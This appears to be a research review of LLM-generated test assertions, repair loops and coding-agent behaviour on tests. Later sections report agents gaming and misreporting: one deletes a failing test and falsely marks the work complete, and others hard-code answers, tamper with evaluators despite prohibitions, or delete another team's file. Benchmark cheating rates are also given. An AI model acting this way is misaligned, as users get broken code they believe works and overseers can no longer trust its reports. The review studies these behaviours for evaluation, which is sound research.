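In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) edited short Java and Python programs without changing their behaviour, for example by renaming a variable or adding an empty `else` branch. Eight models then wrote new tests for the edited code. The pass rate fell from 100% to 79%, and branch coverage, the share of decision outcomes that the tests exercise, fell from 76% to 69%. After edits that did change behaviour, the pass rate was 66% and branch coverage was 61%.

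The drop after harmless edits reflects how unstable the models were when they wrote tests again from scratch, not a failure of exact assertions. Haroon and colleagues ran the original tests on the edited programs to confirm that the edits were harmless, and those tests still passed. Part of the drop may also come from selection. The study kept only programs for which a model's first set of tests had passed in full, so a second attempt at the same unedited code might have done worse too.

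More than 99% of the tests that failed after a behaviour-changing edit had passed on the original program. Haroon and colleagues treat each edit as a new requirement, so they count these failures against the models. If the edit had been an accidental bug, these tests would have caught it.

To measure brittleness directly, a builder should keep the tests fixed, make harmless edits to the program, and count how many tests fail.

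### Signs of weakening in the text

A tool can also look for weakening without running any tests, by comparing the assertion's text before and after a repair. The most obvious signs are an equality check that has become a null check and a drop in the number of assertions. *ProgramBench* (2026) uses an automatic checker that flags several others:

- The test checks only that the program exited without an error.
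- The test accepts either of two outputs.
- The test looks for a very short string, such as a single asterisk.
- The test catches its own failure and carries on.

Such rules take almost no effort to apply and would catch ChatAssert's null check. But they classify an assertion by its form, which is only loosely related to what it detects.

*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) uses a classifier to sort 86,156 test-file changes by coding agents into eight categories. The five weak categories include changes with no assertion and changes that check only whether something exists. Any change that compares values falls into one of the three strong categories. The classifier matched human reviewers' categories for 87% of a sample, and it rated 80% of all the changes as weak. The 80% figure probably overstates the problem because the classifier reads only added lines, so a small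 edit to a file full of good assertions can count as having none.

*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) rates `assertTrue(x)` as weak when `x` is a plain variable, but rates `assertTrue(x > 5)` and `assertTrue(is_valid(x))` as strong. Whether the last of these is really strong depends on what `is_valid` does, which the researchers' tool does not examine. The tool also could not parse the assertion style of pytest, a popular Python test framework, and the researchers acknowledge that this invalidates their direct comparison of human and agent assertions.

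ChatAssert's second attempt, `assertTrue(cm.count("default") > 0)`, and the mechanical repair, `assertEquals(0, cm.count("default"))`, are both strong assertions by the definitions in the two studies, but the repair kills fewer mutants than the looser `assertTrue(n > 0)`.

The prefix can make even a correct equality check useless. *SWE Atlas* (2026) gives the example of a function that processes email and a mutant of it that does nothing and returns 0. GPT-5.4 wrote a test in which all the messages had already been seen, so there was nothing to process and its three exact assertions also held for the mutant. The reference solution used scenarios with visible effects, such as deleting messages so that the mailbox shrinks from three to one, and its assertions failed on the mutant.

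An assertion count can also fall without the tests getting weaker, since a developer may have moved the checks into a helper method. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about test smells, which are patterns in test code that suggest poor design. A test with one of these smells may be hard to maintain but still detect faults reliably.

Static signs are therefore best used to pick out suspicious repairs for mutation testing. A builder should also mutation-test a random sample of the other repairs, because a repair that only changes the expected value shows none of these signs.

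### Combining the measures in TAM-Eval

*TAM-Eval* (Bruches, Alperovich and colleagues, 2026) reports pass rate, coverage and mutation score separately. Its benchmark has 1,539 tasks from Python, Java and Go projects, in which a model must create, repair or update a test file. The model gets up to three attempts and receives error messages after a failure. Coverage and mutation results are percentage-point gains over the test file the model started with.

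| Model | Pass rate | Coverage gain | Mutation gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.4% | 20.8 | 11.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8% | 16.3 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 18.6% | 8.6 | 4.8 |
| Devstral-Small | 11.0% | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.3% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.9% | 4.8 | 2.6 |

The models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the design suits a repair loop well. In 31% of the repair tasks, the starting tests lacked assertions or other checks. Such tests can still pass, so a loop that responds only to failures would leave them unchanged, whereas mutation gain rewards a model for putting the checks back.

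The overall averages combine very different results across languages. GPT-5 raised the mutation score by 28.1 points on Go but by only 1.9 on Java and 0.5 on Python. Go makes up 39% of the tasks and accounts for about 94% of GPT-5's overall gain. On Java, 29% of GPT-5's tests passed, but they did little to improve fault detection.

The number of assertions was a poor guide to whether they checked anything. On Java, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an average of 66 assertions per file and Qwen3 Coder wrote 15. Both had pass rates of about 6%, and neither raised the mutation score by more than 0.2 points.

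Pass rate also strongly affects the mutation column. Dividing each model's mutation gain by its pass rate gives 26 to 28 points for five of the six models and 21 for Devstral-Small. If failed attempts count as zero gain, as the low averages suggest, the models differ much more in how often they produce a working file than in how strong their working tests are. To compare assertion strength, a builder should also report the mutation gain on tasks that every model passed, as Shared Kill Golden does.

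## What experiments on assertion-writing loops found

Li and colleagues compared ChatAssert with a single prompt on 500 tests from 38 open-source Java projects. They removed one human-written assertion from each test and had each method write a replacement. They kept the text strings in the tests, whereas Hayet and colleagues had evaluated ChatAssert on the same tests with a generic marker in place of every string, which made the task easier. All 500 human-written assertions passed on the current programs, so every test had at least one right answer.

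The single prompt contained the focal method, the setup method and the test prefix. The model wrote one assertion and got no feedback on whether it passed. ChatAssert added code summaries, examples and a repair loop. Both methods ran on Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight coding model, and on GPT-5-mini.

### Pass rate and Kill Golden both rise

The results in the table are percentages. Kill Golden compares each assertion's kills with those of the human-written assertion and scores a failing test as zero.

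| Model | Method | Pass rate | Kill Golden | Ran but failed | Crashed or did not compile | No assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Single prompt | 55.0 | 50.8 | 23.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | ChatAssert | 68.4 | 59.0 | 0.8 | 28.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | Single prompt | 61.4 | 54.6 | 17.2 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | ChatAssert | 73.2 | 61.6 | 0.2 | 25.4 | 1.2 |

ChatAssert did better on both main measures with both models. It is a better choice than the single prompt for someone with a fixed set of tests who wants to catch as many faults as possible.

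The "ran but failed" column shows that, with Qwen, the single prompt left 117 tests with a failed assertion and ChatAssert left only four. That is 113 fewer failures, but there were only 67 more passes. The other 46 correspond to 34 more crashes or compilation errors and 12 more tests with no assertion. These are net figures, since individual tests may have moved in either direction, but they suggest that the loop is better at getting rid of failed assertions than at finding working ones.

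With GPT-5-mini, ChatAssert took 51 seconds per test and cost $3.13 for the whole set, while the single prompt took four seconds per test and cost seven cents for the set. ChatAssert's $3.13 would have paid for about 45 single prompts per test, so some of its lead may come from having more tries.

A smaller check with GPT-5 gave similar results. The pass rate rose from 61.6% with the single prompt to 73.8% with ChatAssert, and Kill Golden rose from 53.5% to 59.6%. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5-mini on Kill Golden with either method. This fits the idea that missing facts, such as the declaration of `poolKey`, limited the models. But all three models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at working around a missing fact.

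### Strength on the tests that every method passed

Dividing Kill Golden by the pass rate gives a rough estimate of the average strength of the assertions that passed. This estimate falls from 92% to 86% with Qwen, from 89% to 84% with GPT-5-mini and from 87% to 81% with GPT-5. It is rough because the pass rate covers all 500 tests, while Kill Golden covers only the 362 usable for mutation testing.

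With Qwen, ChatAssert increased the number of passing tests by 24% and reduced their average strength by about 6.5%. The increase in passing tests outweighs the loss of strength, so the total, Kill Golden, rises even though the average falls.

The averages above still compare different sets of tests. Shared Kill Golden removes that problem by using only tests that every method in the comparison passed, which left 152 for Qwen and 183 for GPT-5-mini. Here ChatAssert scores lower than the single prompt:

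| | Qwen3-Coder-30B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 92.77 | 91.65 |
| ChatAssert | 87.54 | 86.31 |
| `assertTrue(true)` | 39.83 | 41.88 |
| Single prompt, minus `assertTrue(true)` | 52.94 | 49.77 |
| ChatAssert, minus `assertTrue(true)` | 47.71 | 44.43 |
| Share of the assertions' contribution lost | 9.9% | 10.7% |

A drop of about five points is about a tenth of what the assertions contribute, though it is small relative to a score of 92.

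An average loss of a tenth could happen in different ways. With Qwen, 15 of the 152 assertions might have become completely trivial while the rest stayed as strong as before, or nearly all of them might have become slightly weaker. A builder could catch the first kind of damage with a simple rule against null checks, but the second kind would be much harder to notice. Scores for each test would help distinguish the two.

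Li and colleagues ran every method three times, and the ranking by pass rate and by Kill Golden never changed. They also ran each finished test three times and found none that passed on one run and failed on another. ChatAssert's higher totals are therefore unlikely to be due to chance. There is less certainty about its lower strength on shared tests, because the paper doesn't report how much Shared Kill Golden varied between runs. The drop is almost the same size with both models, which is some evidence that it is real, but the two results aren't independent because both models worked on the same pool of tests.

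### Harder tests, longer prompts or weaker repairs

Li and colleagues also grouped ChatAssert's assertions by the stage at which each first passed, with the initial generation as stage 1. Later stages added more passing assertions, but these had lower and lower Kill Golden scores. They take this as further evidence that execution feedback pushes the model towards assertions that are easier to satisfy.

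But easy tests leave the loop early, so the later assertions might be weak only because the remaining tests are hard. *AfterVibe* (2026) gives an example from a loop that improves written specifications for code, where tasks left the loop once they reached the top score. The pass rate on one group of checks fell from 60.0% to 45.5% in later rounds, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of the remaining tasks. Yet 26 of the 31 tasks improved at least once, so the rates by round alone could easily give the false impression that the loop was doing harm.

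The prefix can also distort the stage scores. Suppose two assertions each catch half of the faults that their prefixes miss. If one prefix alone catches 60% of the faults that the human-written test catches, and the other catches 20%, the two tests score 80% and 60%. A stage whose prefixes catch fewer faults will therefore look worse even if its assertions are just as good. Scoring `assertTrue(true)` on each stage's own tests and subtracting that score would correct for this.

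Shared Kill Golden avoids both problems by comparing the same tests, but ChatAssert and the single prompt still give the model different information. With Qwen, ChatAssert's prompts averaged a total of 8,882 tokens (words or parts of words) per test, compared with 349 for the single prompt. Some of those tokens come from repeated attempts, but the first request also contains code summaries and sometimes examples. Extra material can weaken assertions even without repair. In a separate experiment with no loop, Li and colleagues added the values of all local variables to GPT-5-mini's prompt. The pass rate rose from 80.4% to 84.4%, but Shared Kill Golden fell from 90.9% to 88.7%.

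The shared tests are also ones that the single prompt solved in one attempt. ChatAssert probably solved many of them at the first attempt too, and tests that needed no repair don't show the effect of repair. Suppose it repaired 30 of the 152 shared Qwen tests. Those repairs would explain the whole gap only if each lost about 26 points on average, or half of what an assertion normally contributes. That is quite possible, since replacing a good assertion with a null check could lose all of that contribution. But if ChatAssert's first attempts were already weaker than the single prompt's, its prompts would be partly responsible for the gap.

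Anybody with ChatAssert's logs could easily check this by splitting the shared tests into those that passed at the first attempt and those that needed a repair, then comparing each group with the single prompt. Repair can't explain a gap between the single prompt and the tests that passed at the first attempt.

#### The guardrail control

Another result suggests that prompt wording matters a good deal. Li and colleagues' method includes rules, which they call guardrails, against fragile assertions. Under these rules, the model should avoid comparing the printed form of an object, relying on the order of a set or copying identifiers that can change. It should instead check the size of a collection or a stable field. Li and colleagues added the guardrails to the single prompt and to ChatAssert to test whether these rules explained their method's advantage.

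| Model | Method | Pass rate without and with the rules | Kill Golden without and with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Single prompt | 55.0 → 54.4 | 50.76 → 49.48 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | ChatAssert | 68.4 → 68.2 | 59.00 → 58.12 |
| GPT-5-mini | Single prompt | 61.4 → 59.6 | 54.58 → 53.39 |
| GPT-5-mini | ChatAssert | 73.2 → 73.4 | 61.56 → 56.87 |

The rules did not help either method, so they alone can't explain the advantage. In the last row, ChatAssert with GPT-5-mini passed as many tests as before, but its Kill Golden score surprisingly fell by 4.7 points. Its lead over the single prompt on that measure halved, from 7.0 points to 3.5.

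One possible explanation is that the rules made it seem reasonable for GPT-5-mini to loosen an assertion after a failure. If a test fails on an exact comparison and the prompt discourages exact comparisons, checking only the size of a list looks like good practice. But the same rules barely affected ChatAssert with Qwen, so the effect isn't universal. Some of the lost strength may also have been worth losing, because mutation testing doesn't penalise fragile assertions. The loop was the same with and without the rules, so a builder who adds a sensible-sounding rule to a repair prompt should measure assertion strength again, even if the pass rate hasn't changed.

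#### Evidence that repair helps

Hayet and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of repair by switching off one ChatAssert feature at a time. With GPT-3.5 and every feature on, ChatAssert's first candidate matched the human-written assertion in 45% of tests. Without dynamic repair, which returns the error message from a failed run, that figure fell to 35%. Code summaries and examples were still in the prompt, so the longer prompt can't explain the difference.

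This is good evidence that repair often turns a wrong assertion into the right one, as it did with OrientDB's "dirty" flag. It is compatible with the results on shared tests, because the same loop could turn some failed assertions into exact matches and others into null checks, and a count of exact matches would include only the first group.

Hayet and colleagues also compared ChatAssert with an older tool, TECO, on the strength of assertions that did not match the human-written one. ChatAssert's assertions killed more mutants than TECO's, with a Cliff's delta of 0.51 when dynamic repair was on and 0.38 when it was off. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random ChatAssert assertion kills more mutants than a random TECO one, minus the chance of the reverse. The larger advantage with repair on suggests that repair does not weaken assertions, but the evidence is weak because each comparison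 leaves out that version's exact matches, so the two effect sizes come from different sets of tests.

ChatAssert as a whole very likely writes somewhat weaker assertions than a single prompt does on tests that both can pass. Repair is a plausible cause, and the connection test shows how it can weaken assertions, but the experiments have not established that it is the cause.

### Assertion strength in other repair loops

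Li and colleagues presented their paper in October 2026, and no independent replication has appeared. Most other studies of repair loops count passing tests. Kiecker and colleagues, for example, counted completed tasks in each round, which doesn't show how good the later passes are.

*SPARC* (2026) describes a generator of C tests and reports what happened to 282 of them. At the first attempt, 235 passed, and the repair loop fixed 31 of the rest and dropped the other 16. SPARC's mutation scores are for whole test suites, in which repaired tests make up only about 12%, so even very weak repairs would be hard to see. *YATE* reports that a generator that relies on repair killed about 20% more mutants than its competitors. That result could also hide weak repairs, because a suite can kill more mutants by containing more working tests.

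For the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating Self-Correcting LLM Agents for Robust Test Assertion Generation*, Galitianu (2026) built a loop that returns surviving mutants to the model along with error messages. The experiment used 112 Java tests from two projects, and the human-written assertions ran successfully in 105 of them. A single prompt to a large Qwen3-Coder model gave 61 valid results, and the loop gave 89. Average strength, measured over the mutants in code that each test executed, rose from 49.9% to 56.0%.

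ChatAssert's average strength fell as it passed more tests, but Galitianu's result shows that passing more tests doesn't have to lower average strength. The stopping rule probably explains the difference. Galitianu's loop continued after a pass if mutants survived, for up to four rounds, and returned the strongest set of assertions it had found. However, the averages for the single prompt and the loop cover different tests. The loop's average could have risen because it strengthened assertions on the easy tests, even if it wrote poor ones for the 28 or so tests that the single prompt couldn't solve.

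Tests that a program change has broken are a better starting point for studying repair. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs*, collected 500 such cases from 15 Java projects. They define the goal of repair as a test that passes on the new program and preserves the original test's intent, which rules out replacing a count check with a null check. Allowing up to three fresh attempts or up to three rounds of feedback improved on a single attempt, and feedback was more efficient, especially in the first round. If this holds for assertions in particular, withholding the error message to prevent weak repairs would be a mistake.

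### A paired experiment

To find out whether pressure to pass weakens assertions, researchers need to repair the same failed assertion in several ways. The paired branches that *LLM-Based Test Generation* proposes would do this, provided that every branch has the same information and budget. For assertions, the experiment could work as follows:

1. Collect assertions that compiled, ran and failed. The single prompt in Li and colleagues' experiment produced 117 with Qwen and 86 with GPT-5-mini.
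2. Give each failed assertion and its error message to the model with a request to make the test pass.
3. Give the same model the same assertion and message, but ask it to correct any mistake without checking less. Allow it to answer that it lacks a fact or that the program looks wrong, and make clear that a failing test is an acceptable result.
4. Ask the model for a fresh assertion from the original prompt, without the failed attempt or the message.
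5. Repeat each request several times and keep every answer, including the ones that fail.
6. Measure the strength of each answer on the same mutants, subtract the score of `assertTrue(true)`, and compare the results within each test.

Keeping every answer prevents the stopping rule from selecting weak ones. Researchers can apply YATE's replacement rule to the failing answers and then score them, but they should report these scores separately from those of assertions that passed unaided.

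If the model writes clearly weaker assertions when asked to make the test pass than when asked to correct mistakes without checking less, the request to pass must be responsible, because the test, the failed assertion and the error message are the same in both prompts. If both prompts produce equally weak assertions, but fresh assertions written without seeing the failure are stronger, then seeing the failure weakens them. If all three sets are equally weak, either the test is hard or the prompts lack something the model needs, such as a declaration. Adding the missing declaration to all three prompts would separate those two explanations.

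Program repair researchers already use designs like this. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) compares three methods, each starting from the same failing program. One rewrites the lines that the tests mark as most suspicious, another rewrites a random stretch of code of the same length, and the third writes a new solution. The researchers decided in advance that the targeted rewrite would succeed only if, in at least two model families, it beat both alternatives and exceeded the random rewrite by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points. A study of assertions would benefit from a similar rule, because researchers can measure strength in many ways and could easily pick the measure with the most striking result.

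The fresh attempts are worth running because they show whether a decline comes from repeated rewriting or from chance. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), the share of valid answers rose from 45% to 87% after two repairs. The researchers then deliberately introduced a mismatch into the prompt, and by the sixth round only 12% were valid. Independent attempts with the same budget stayed between 47% and 85% throughout, so the collapse came from repeatedly rewriting the same answer, not from chance. The size of the collapse is weak evidence about test loops, since the experiment was a stress test and a loop like ChatAssert stops rewriting once a test passes.

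The main practical obstacle is the small number of tests. If failed assertions are usable for mutation testing as often as the other tests in Li and colleagues' set, about 85 would remain for Qwen and 62 for GPT-5-mini. Repeating each repair would reduce the random variation in the model's answers, but it wouldn't add tests. The 500 broken tests that Chen, Chen and colleagues collected could provide enough. Each passed on the old version of its program, so researchers could measure how strong its assertions were before asking a model to repair it.

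## What coding agents do to tests in benchmarks and real projects

ChatAssert asks a model for one assertion at a time and decides when to stop. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that can read and edit a project's files, run commands and decide for itself when the job is done. When a test fails, the agent can fix the program, rewrite the assertion, delete the test or tell the user that it is stuck.

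An agent can end up with passing tests that deserve little trust in three ways:

- It can weaken or delete a test, for example by replacing the count in the connection test with a null check.
- It can fit the program to fixed tests. It might make `count` return 1 whenever the key is `poolKey`, without counting anything.
- It can overlook an outdated test. Suppose a test adds the same connection twice and checks that the count is above zero. If a developer then changes `add` to ignore duplicates, the count drops from 2 to 1 and the test still passes, but it does not check the new rule.

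An agent can hard-code an answer or overlook an outdated test without editing any assertions, so a search for weakened assertions would miss both.

### Tests in merged pull requests

Milanese and colleagues collected 114,134 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) merged into 391 Java projects between January 2025 and April 2026. They found traces of a coding agent, such as a bot account or a co-author line, in 18,375 of them and treated the other 95,759 as human work.

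If agents routinely got tests to pass by weakening them, their pull requests should contain many edited or deleted tests and few assertions. The results mostly point the other way:

| What the pull request did | Odds ratio, agent-supported against human |
|---|---|
| Changed test code | 1.65 |
| Added tests | 1.50 to 1.58 |
| Modified existing tests | 0.70 to 0.76 |
| Deleted tests | 0.51 to 0.77 |
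| Included an oracle in the tests it added | 1.71 |
| Added assertions when it modified tests | 1.31 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 80% of human additions had an oracle, for instance, the odds would be 4 to 1. An odds ratio of 1.71 would raise them to 6.84 to 1, or 87%.

These estimates compare pull requests of similar size within the same project. That matters because some projects use agents far more than others, and those projects may also have different testing habits. When Milanese and colleagues pooled all the projects, agent-supported and human pull requests changed test code about equally often, at 60.1% and 59.4%. The size of most within-project differences, and sometimes their direction, varied considerably between projects.

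Milanese, Vitale and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests*, which covered four programming languages. They read a sample of 339 agent-supported and 294 human pull requests that touched tests. Of the agent-supported ones, 0.9% deleted tests while changing the program, compared with 4.8% of the human ones.

One apparent sign of weakening in that study comes from a single outlier. Agent-supported pull requests with tests added an average of 4.1 cases of Unknown Test, a smell that means a test has no assertions, compared with 1.9 for human ones. One agent-supported pull request added 7,624 cases, and without it the agent average would be about 1.4.

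A low test-deletion rate isn't always a good sign. Milanese and colleagues cite an older study of six Java programs by Pinto and colleagues, in which developers deleted tests that failed after a change more often than they repaired them. Usually the code those tests exercised no longer existed. Agents may delete fewer tests because they protect them, because they remove less code, or because they leave useless tests behind.

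#### What a merged pull request hides

Data on merged pull requests exclude any agent work that a reviewer rejected for poor tests. If a reviewer asked for better assertions before merging, the data contain only the improved version. Many agent-supported pull requests may also include tests that a person wrote.

The bigger gap is that a pull request may not show assertions weakened during the repair loop. Suppose an agent writes an exact count check that fails twice, then replaces it with `assertNotNull(cm)` before committing anything. The pull request then shows a new test with an assertion. In the table above, that test would count in the agents' favour, because Milanese and colleagues recorded whether a test had an oracle, not how many faults the oracle would detect.

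Their results are therefore good evidence that agents don't generally strip assertions out of real projects. They provide little evidence about a loss like ChatAssert's, which was about a tenth of what the assertions contribute on tests that a single prompt could also solve. A loss of that size could easily occur without changing any number in the table.

Milanese and colleagues detected no difference in how well the tests covered the changed code in the 95 projects they could build. In pull requests that changed only tests, the agents' tests covered 11.1 percentage points less of the classes they exercised, but that result comes from only 11 projects.

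Milanese and colleagues report that Alves and Teixeira (2026) compared pull requests by AI alone, by people with AI, and by people alone, and found that assertion quality was broadly similar in all three groups and that the AI-only pull requests had higher coverage of the code they changed. Alves and Teixeira drew the human pull requests from the same projects as the AI ones but pooled them for the comparison, so differences between projects could still hide or create an effect.

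*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) graded individual tests on several criteria, including assertion strength. In a project called Quay, 24 of 233 tests (10.3%) by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models had a critical flaw of some kind, compared with 8 of 214 (3.7%) by later models. The study left the older models' tests out of its main comparison because of their lower quality, so its title applies only to the newer models' tests. Among the older models' tests, 66 (28%) had a moderate or critical problem with assertion strength, which suggests that weak assertions were common in at least one real project not long ago.

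### Deleted tests and false reports

Agent transcripts contain the intermediate steps that a pull request leaves out. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, analysed about 8,600 real sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Some came from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff and systems. A language model used a written rubric to judge from each transcript whether the agent had oversold its success, for example by reporting an unfinished task as done.

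In one session, the agent had to convert a set of integration tests, which check that several parts of a program work together. It converted 16 tests in one file but could not get another to pass, so it deleted that one. In its private reasoning, it mentioned the deletion and added that "most of the core functionality remains intact". It then marked the integration tests as converted, with a green tick, in its report to the user.

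A pull request from this session would show 16 modified tests and one deleted test, which might look like ordinary maintenance. The false report makes the deletion harmful because the user, unaware of the failing test, had no reason to look for a bug.

Zhang found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own. "Severe" meant that the behaviour was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code to a live product. The often-quoted figure of about 2% describes the public SWE-chat dataset, and combining the two sources gives roughly 1%. The sources could differ because of the models, the tasks or the users. Each model also handled a different, non-random set of sessions, so the data can't be used to rank models.

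The rate covers false claims of every kind, so the share of sessions in which an agent deleted or weakened a test could be lower or higher. An agent would not be overselling if it weakened a test and reported doing so, or if it wrote a null check that it judged adequate.

### Outdated tests that still pass

Agents modify existing tests less often than people do, and one possible reason is that they don't notice which tests need changing. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, built a benchmark to measure this. They searched the history of ten open-source Java projects for changes in which a developer had updated both the program and its tests. They selected 314 of these changes, and for each one they kept the new program and restored the old tests. The agent then had to update the tests, and the researchers compared its edits with the developer's.

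The agents could run anything but could not edit the program. The prompt warned them that passing tests were not enough if the changed behaviour was "still weakly tested", and it suggested measuring coverage.

One task comes from jsoup, a library for reading web pages. A developer changed how jsoup indents its output, which made several tests fail. A test called `unwrap()` kept passing because it removed all line breaks before comparing the output with the expected text, so it could not detect changes to them. The developer rewrote `unwrap()` to compare the formatted text directly and added a new test for the indentation rule.

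The table averages the results of seven combinations of agent and model. Claude Code and Codex CLI each ran with their own company's model, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, ran with five models.

| Kind of test | Developer's edits that the agents also made | Agents' edits that the developer also made | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails after the change | 68% | 53% | 59.9% |
| Missing | 45% | 64% | 52.9% |
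| Outdated but still passes | 42% | 31% | 35.8% |

F1 combines the other two columns into one score that is high only when both are high. The row for missing tests is not strictly comparable with the others because the agent only had to add a test to the right file.

Every combination did worst on outdated tests that still passed. Shang and colleagues attribute this to the agents' routine of running the tests, finding a failure and fixing it. A test like `unwrap()` never fails, so the routine doesn't lead the agent to it. The warning in the prompt did not solve the problem.

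The missing failure message is probably only part of the explanation, because outdated tests also seem harder to trace to the changed code. Shang and colleagues also ran a simple program that flagged every test directly linked to that code, whether or not the test failed. It found 74% of the failing tests and 59% of the outdated ones. The agents' drop was larger, from 68% to 42%, and the lack of a failure could account for the extra drop. The program can't replace an agent, though, because about 98% of the tests it flagged needed no change.

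The seven combinations had similar overall scores, between 45.7% and 49.4%. Shang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the task and not in any particular model. It may also be that developers choose which passing tests to update partly by taste, in which case no agent could match every choice. The models include Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. Newer versions have since replaced both, so the benchmark needs to be rerun to find out whether the weakness persists.

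On tasks with failing tests, agents averaged between 91% and 99% on a score that gives full marks when every relevant test compiles and passes. But a test that only checked for null would also earn full marks if it passed. The benchmark compares the agents' tests with the developers' by coverage and wording, and it doesn't use mutation testing. It also excluded test changes that affected neither results nor coverage. That rule would usually have excluded changes that only tightened a passing assertion, so the benchmark probably contains few examples of strengthening assertions, which matters most here.

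### Fitting programs to tests, and other cheating

Even when an agent cannot change the tests, it can pass them with a program that does not do its job. Researchers call this test overfitting when the program passes the tests the agent could see but fails others. It can happen on purpose or by accident, as when the agent misunderstands the task in a way that the visible tests don't reveal.

*EvilGenie* (2025) focuses on deliberate reward hacking. It gives agents programming problems that they can easily cheat on by hard-coding the expected answers or editing the test files. The study tried to detect cheating using hidden tests, a language model judge and a check for edited test files, and compared the results with human review. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. A likely reason is that a program with a bug can fail a hidden test even when the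 agent didn't cheat, whereas hard-coded answers are easy to recognise in the code.

Impossible tasks make cheating easier to identify because an agent can pass them only by cheating. The blog post *reward hacking* cites ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark, to support using unsolvable puzzles as this kind of stress test.

The LessWrong post *when agents prefer hacking to failure* describes a similar experiment with four models and 24 scenarios. When a task was impossible, the agents often tampered with the evaluation to make the tests pass, even when the prompt explicitly prohibited it. They often acknowledged that they were being dishonest. GPT-5-mini cheated consistently once the task became impossible, while Llama 4 Maverick rarely did.

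GPT-5-mini is also one of the models that Li and colleagues ran in ChatAssert. A model there that has never seen the declaration of `poolKey` is in a similar position, because it can't work out the right assertion from its prompt.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the model. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, whose tasks let agents skip checks or tamper with the functions that evaluate them, 13 models had rates between 0% and 13.9%. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes the benchmark's finding that the model's written reasoning gave an explicit rationale for the exploit in 72% of the cases, which suggests that models often treat an exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

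#### Current rates

The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

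*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that other models cheated far more often, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, so Opus 5.5 appears to be a real improvement. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a gap of two or three points between the leading models is weak evidence of a real difference.

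Gray Swan (2026) says it funds its public evaluations itself and has full editorial control over them. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, a possible conflict of interest, and has a published policy for handling such conflicts.

Even a 0.8% cheating rate can matter to somebody who uses an agent all day. TechRadar quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day in ordinary work. If an agent meets 20 independent opportunities, each as likely to lead to cheating as the average scenario, the chance that it cheats at least once is about 15% at a rate of 0.8% and about 57% at 4.1%.

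These rates measure cheating in general, not how often agents weaken tests. According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. The headline rate averages over all the scenarios, including this one, which doesn't involve assertions. An agent that honestly settled for `assertNotNull(cm)` because it didn't know the key, or one that overlooked `unwrap()`, would probably not count as cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate therefore doesn't guarantee that its tests are strong.

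Measured cheating rates also depend heavily on the benchmark. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that counts shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying somebody else's work. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11%, but that is nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. Muse Spark 1.3 was next lowest at 39%, and Grok reached 78%. CheatBench co-author Mantas Mazeika told IT Brew that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit this behaviour.

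## Deciding what may change when an assertion fails

Suppose `assertEquals(1, cm.count(poolKey))` fails with the message "expected 1 but was 0". At least three mistakes could produce this message, and each calls for a different action:

| What is wrong | How it could happen in the connection test | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The test code | The prefix never calls `add` | Repair the prefix and leave the assertion alone |
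| The expected value | By design, `count` covers only idle connections, and this one is in use | Change the 1 to 0 and keep the exact comparison |
| The program | `add` loses the connection | Keep the assertion and report the failure |

Changing the assertion when the program is wrong is the most harmful mistake, because the test then passes and nobody has a reason to look for the bug.

### How often generated tests fail

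Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026), in *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, had three models write tests for every class in six Java projects. About 43% of the tests did not pass. About 20% did not compile, and roughly 23% compiled but failed, even after up to five rounds of feedback. The models were newer than those in earlier studies, but all three date from 2024.

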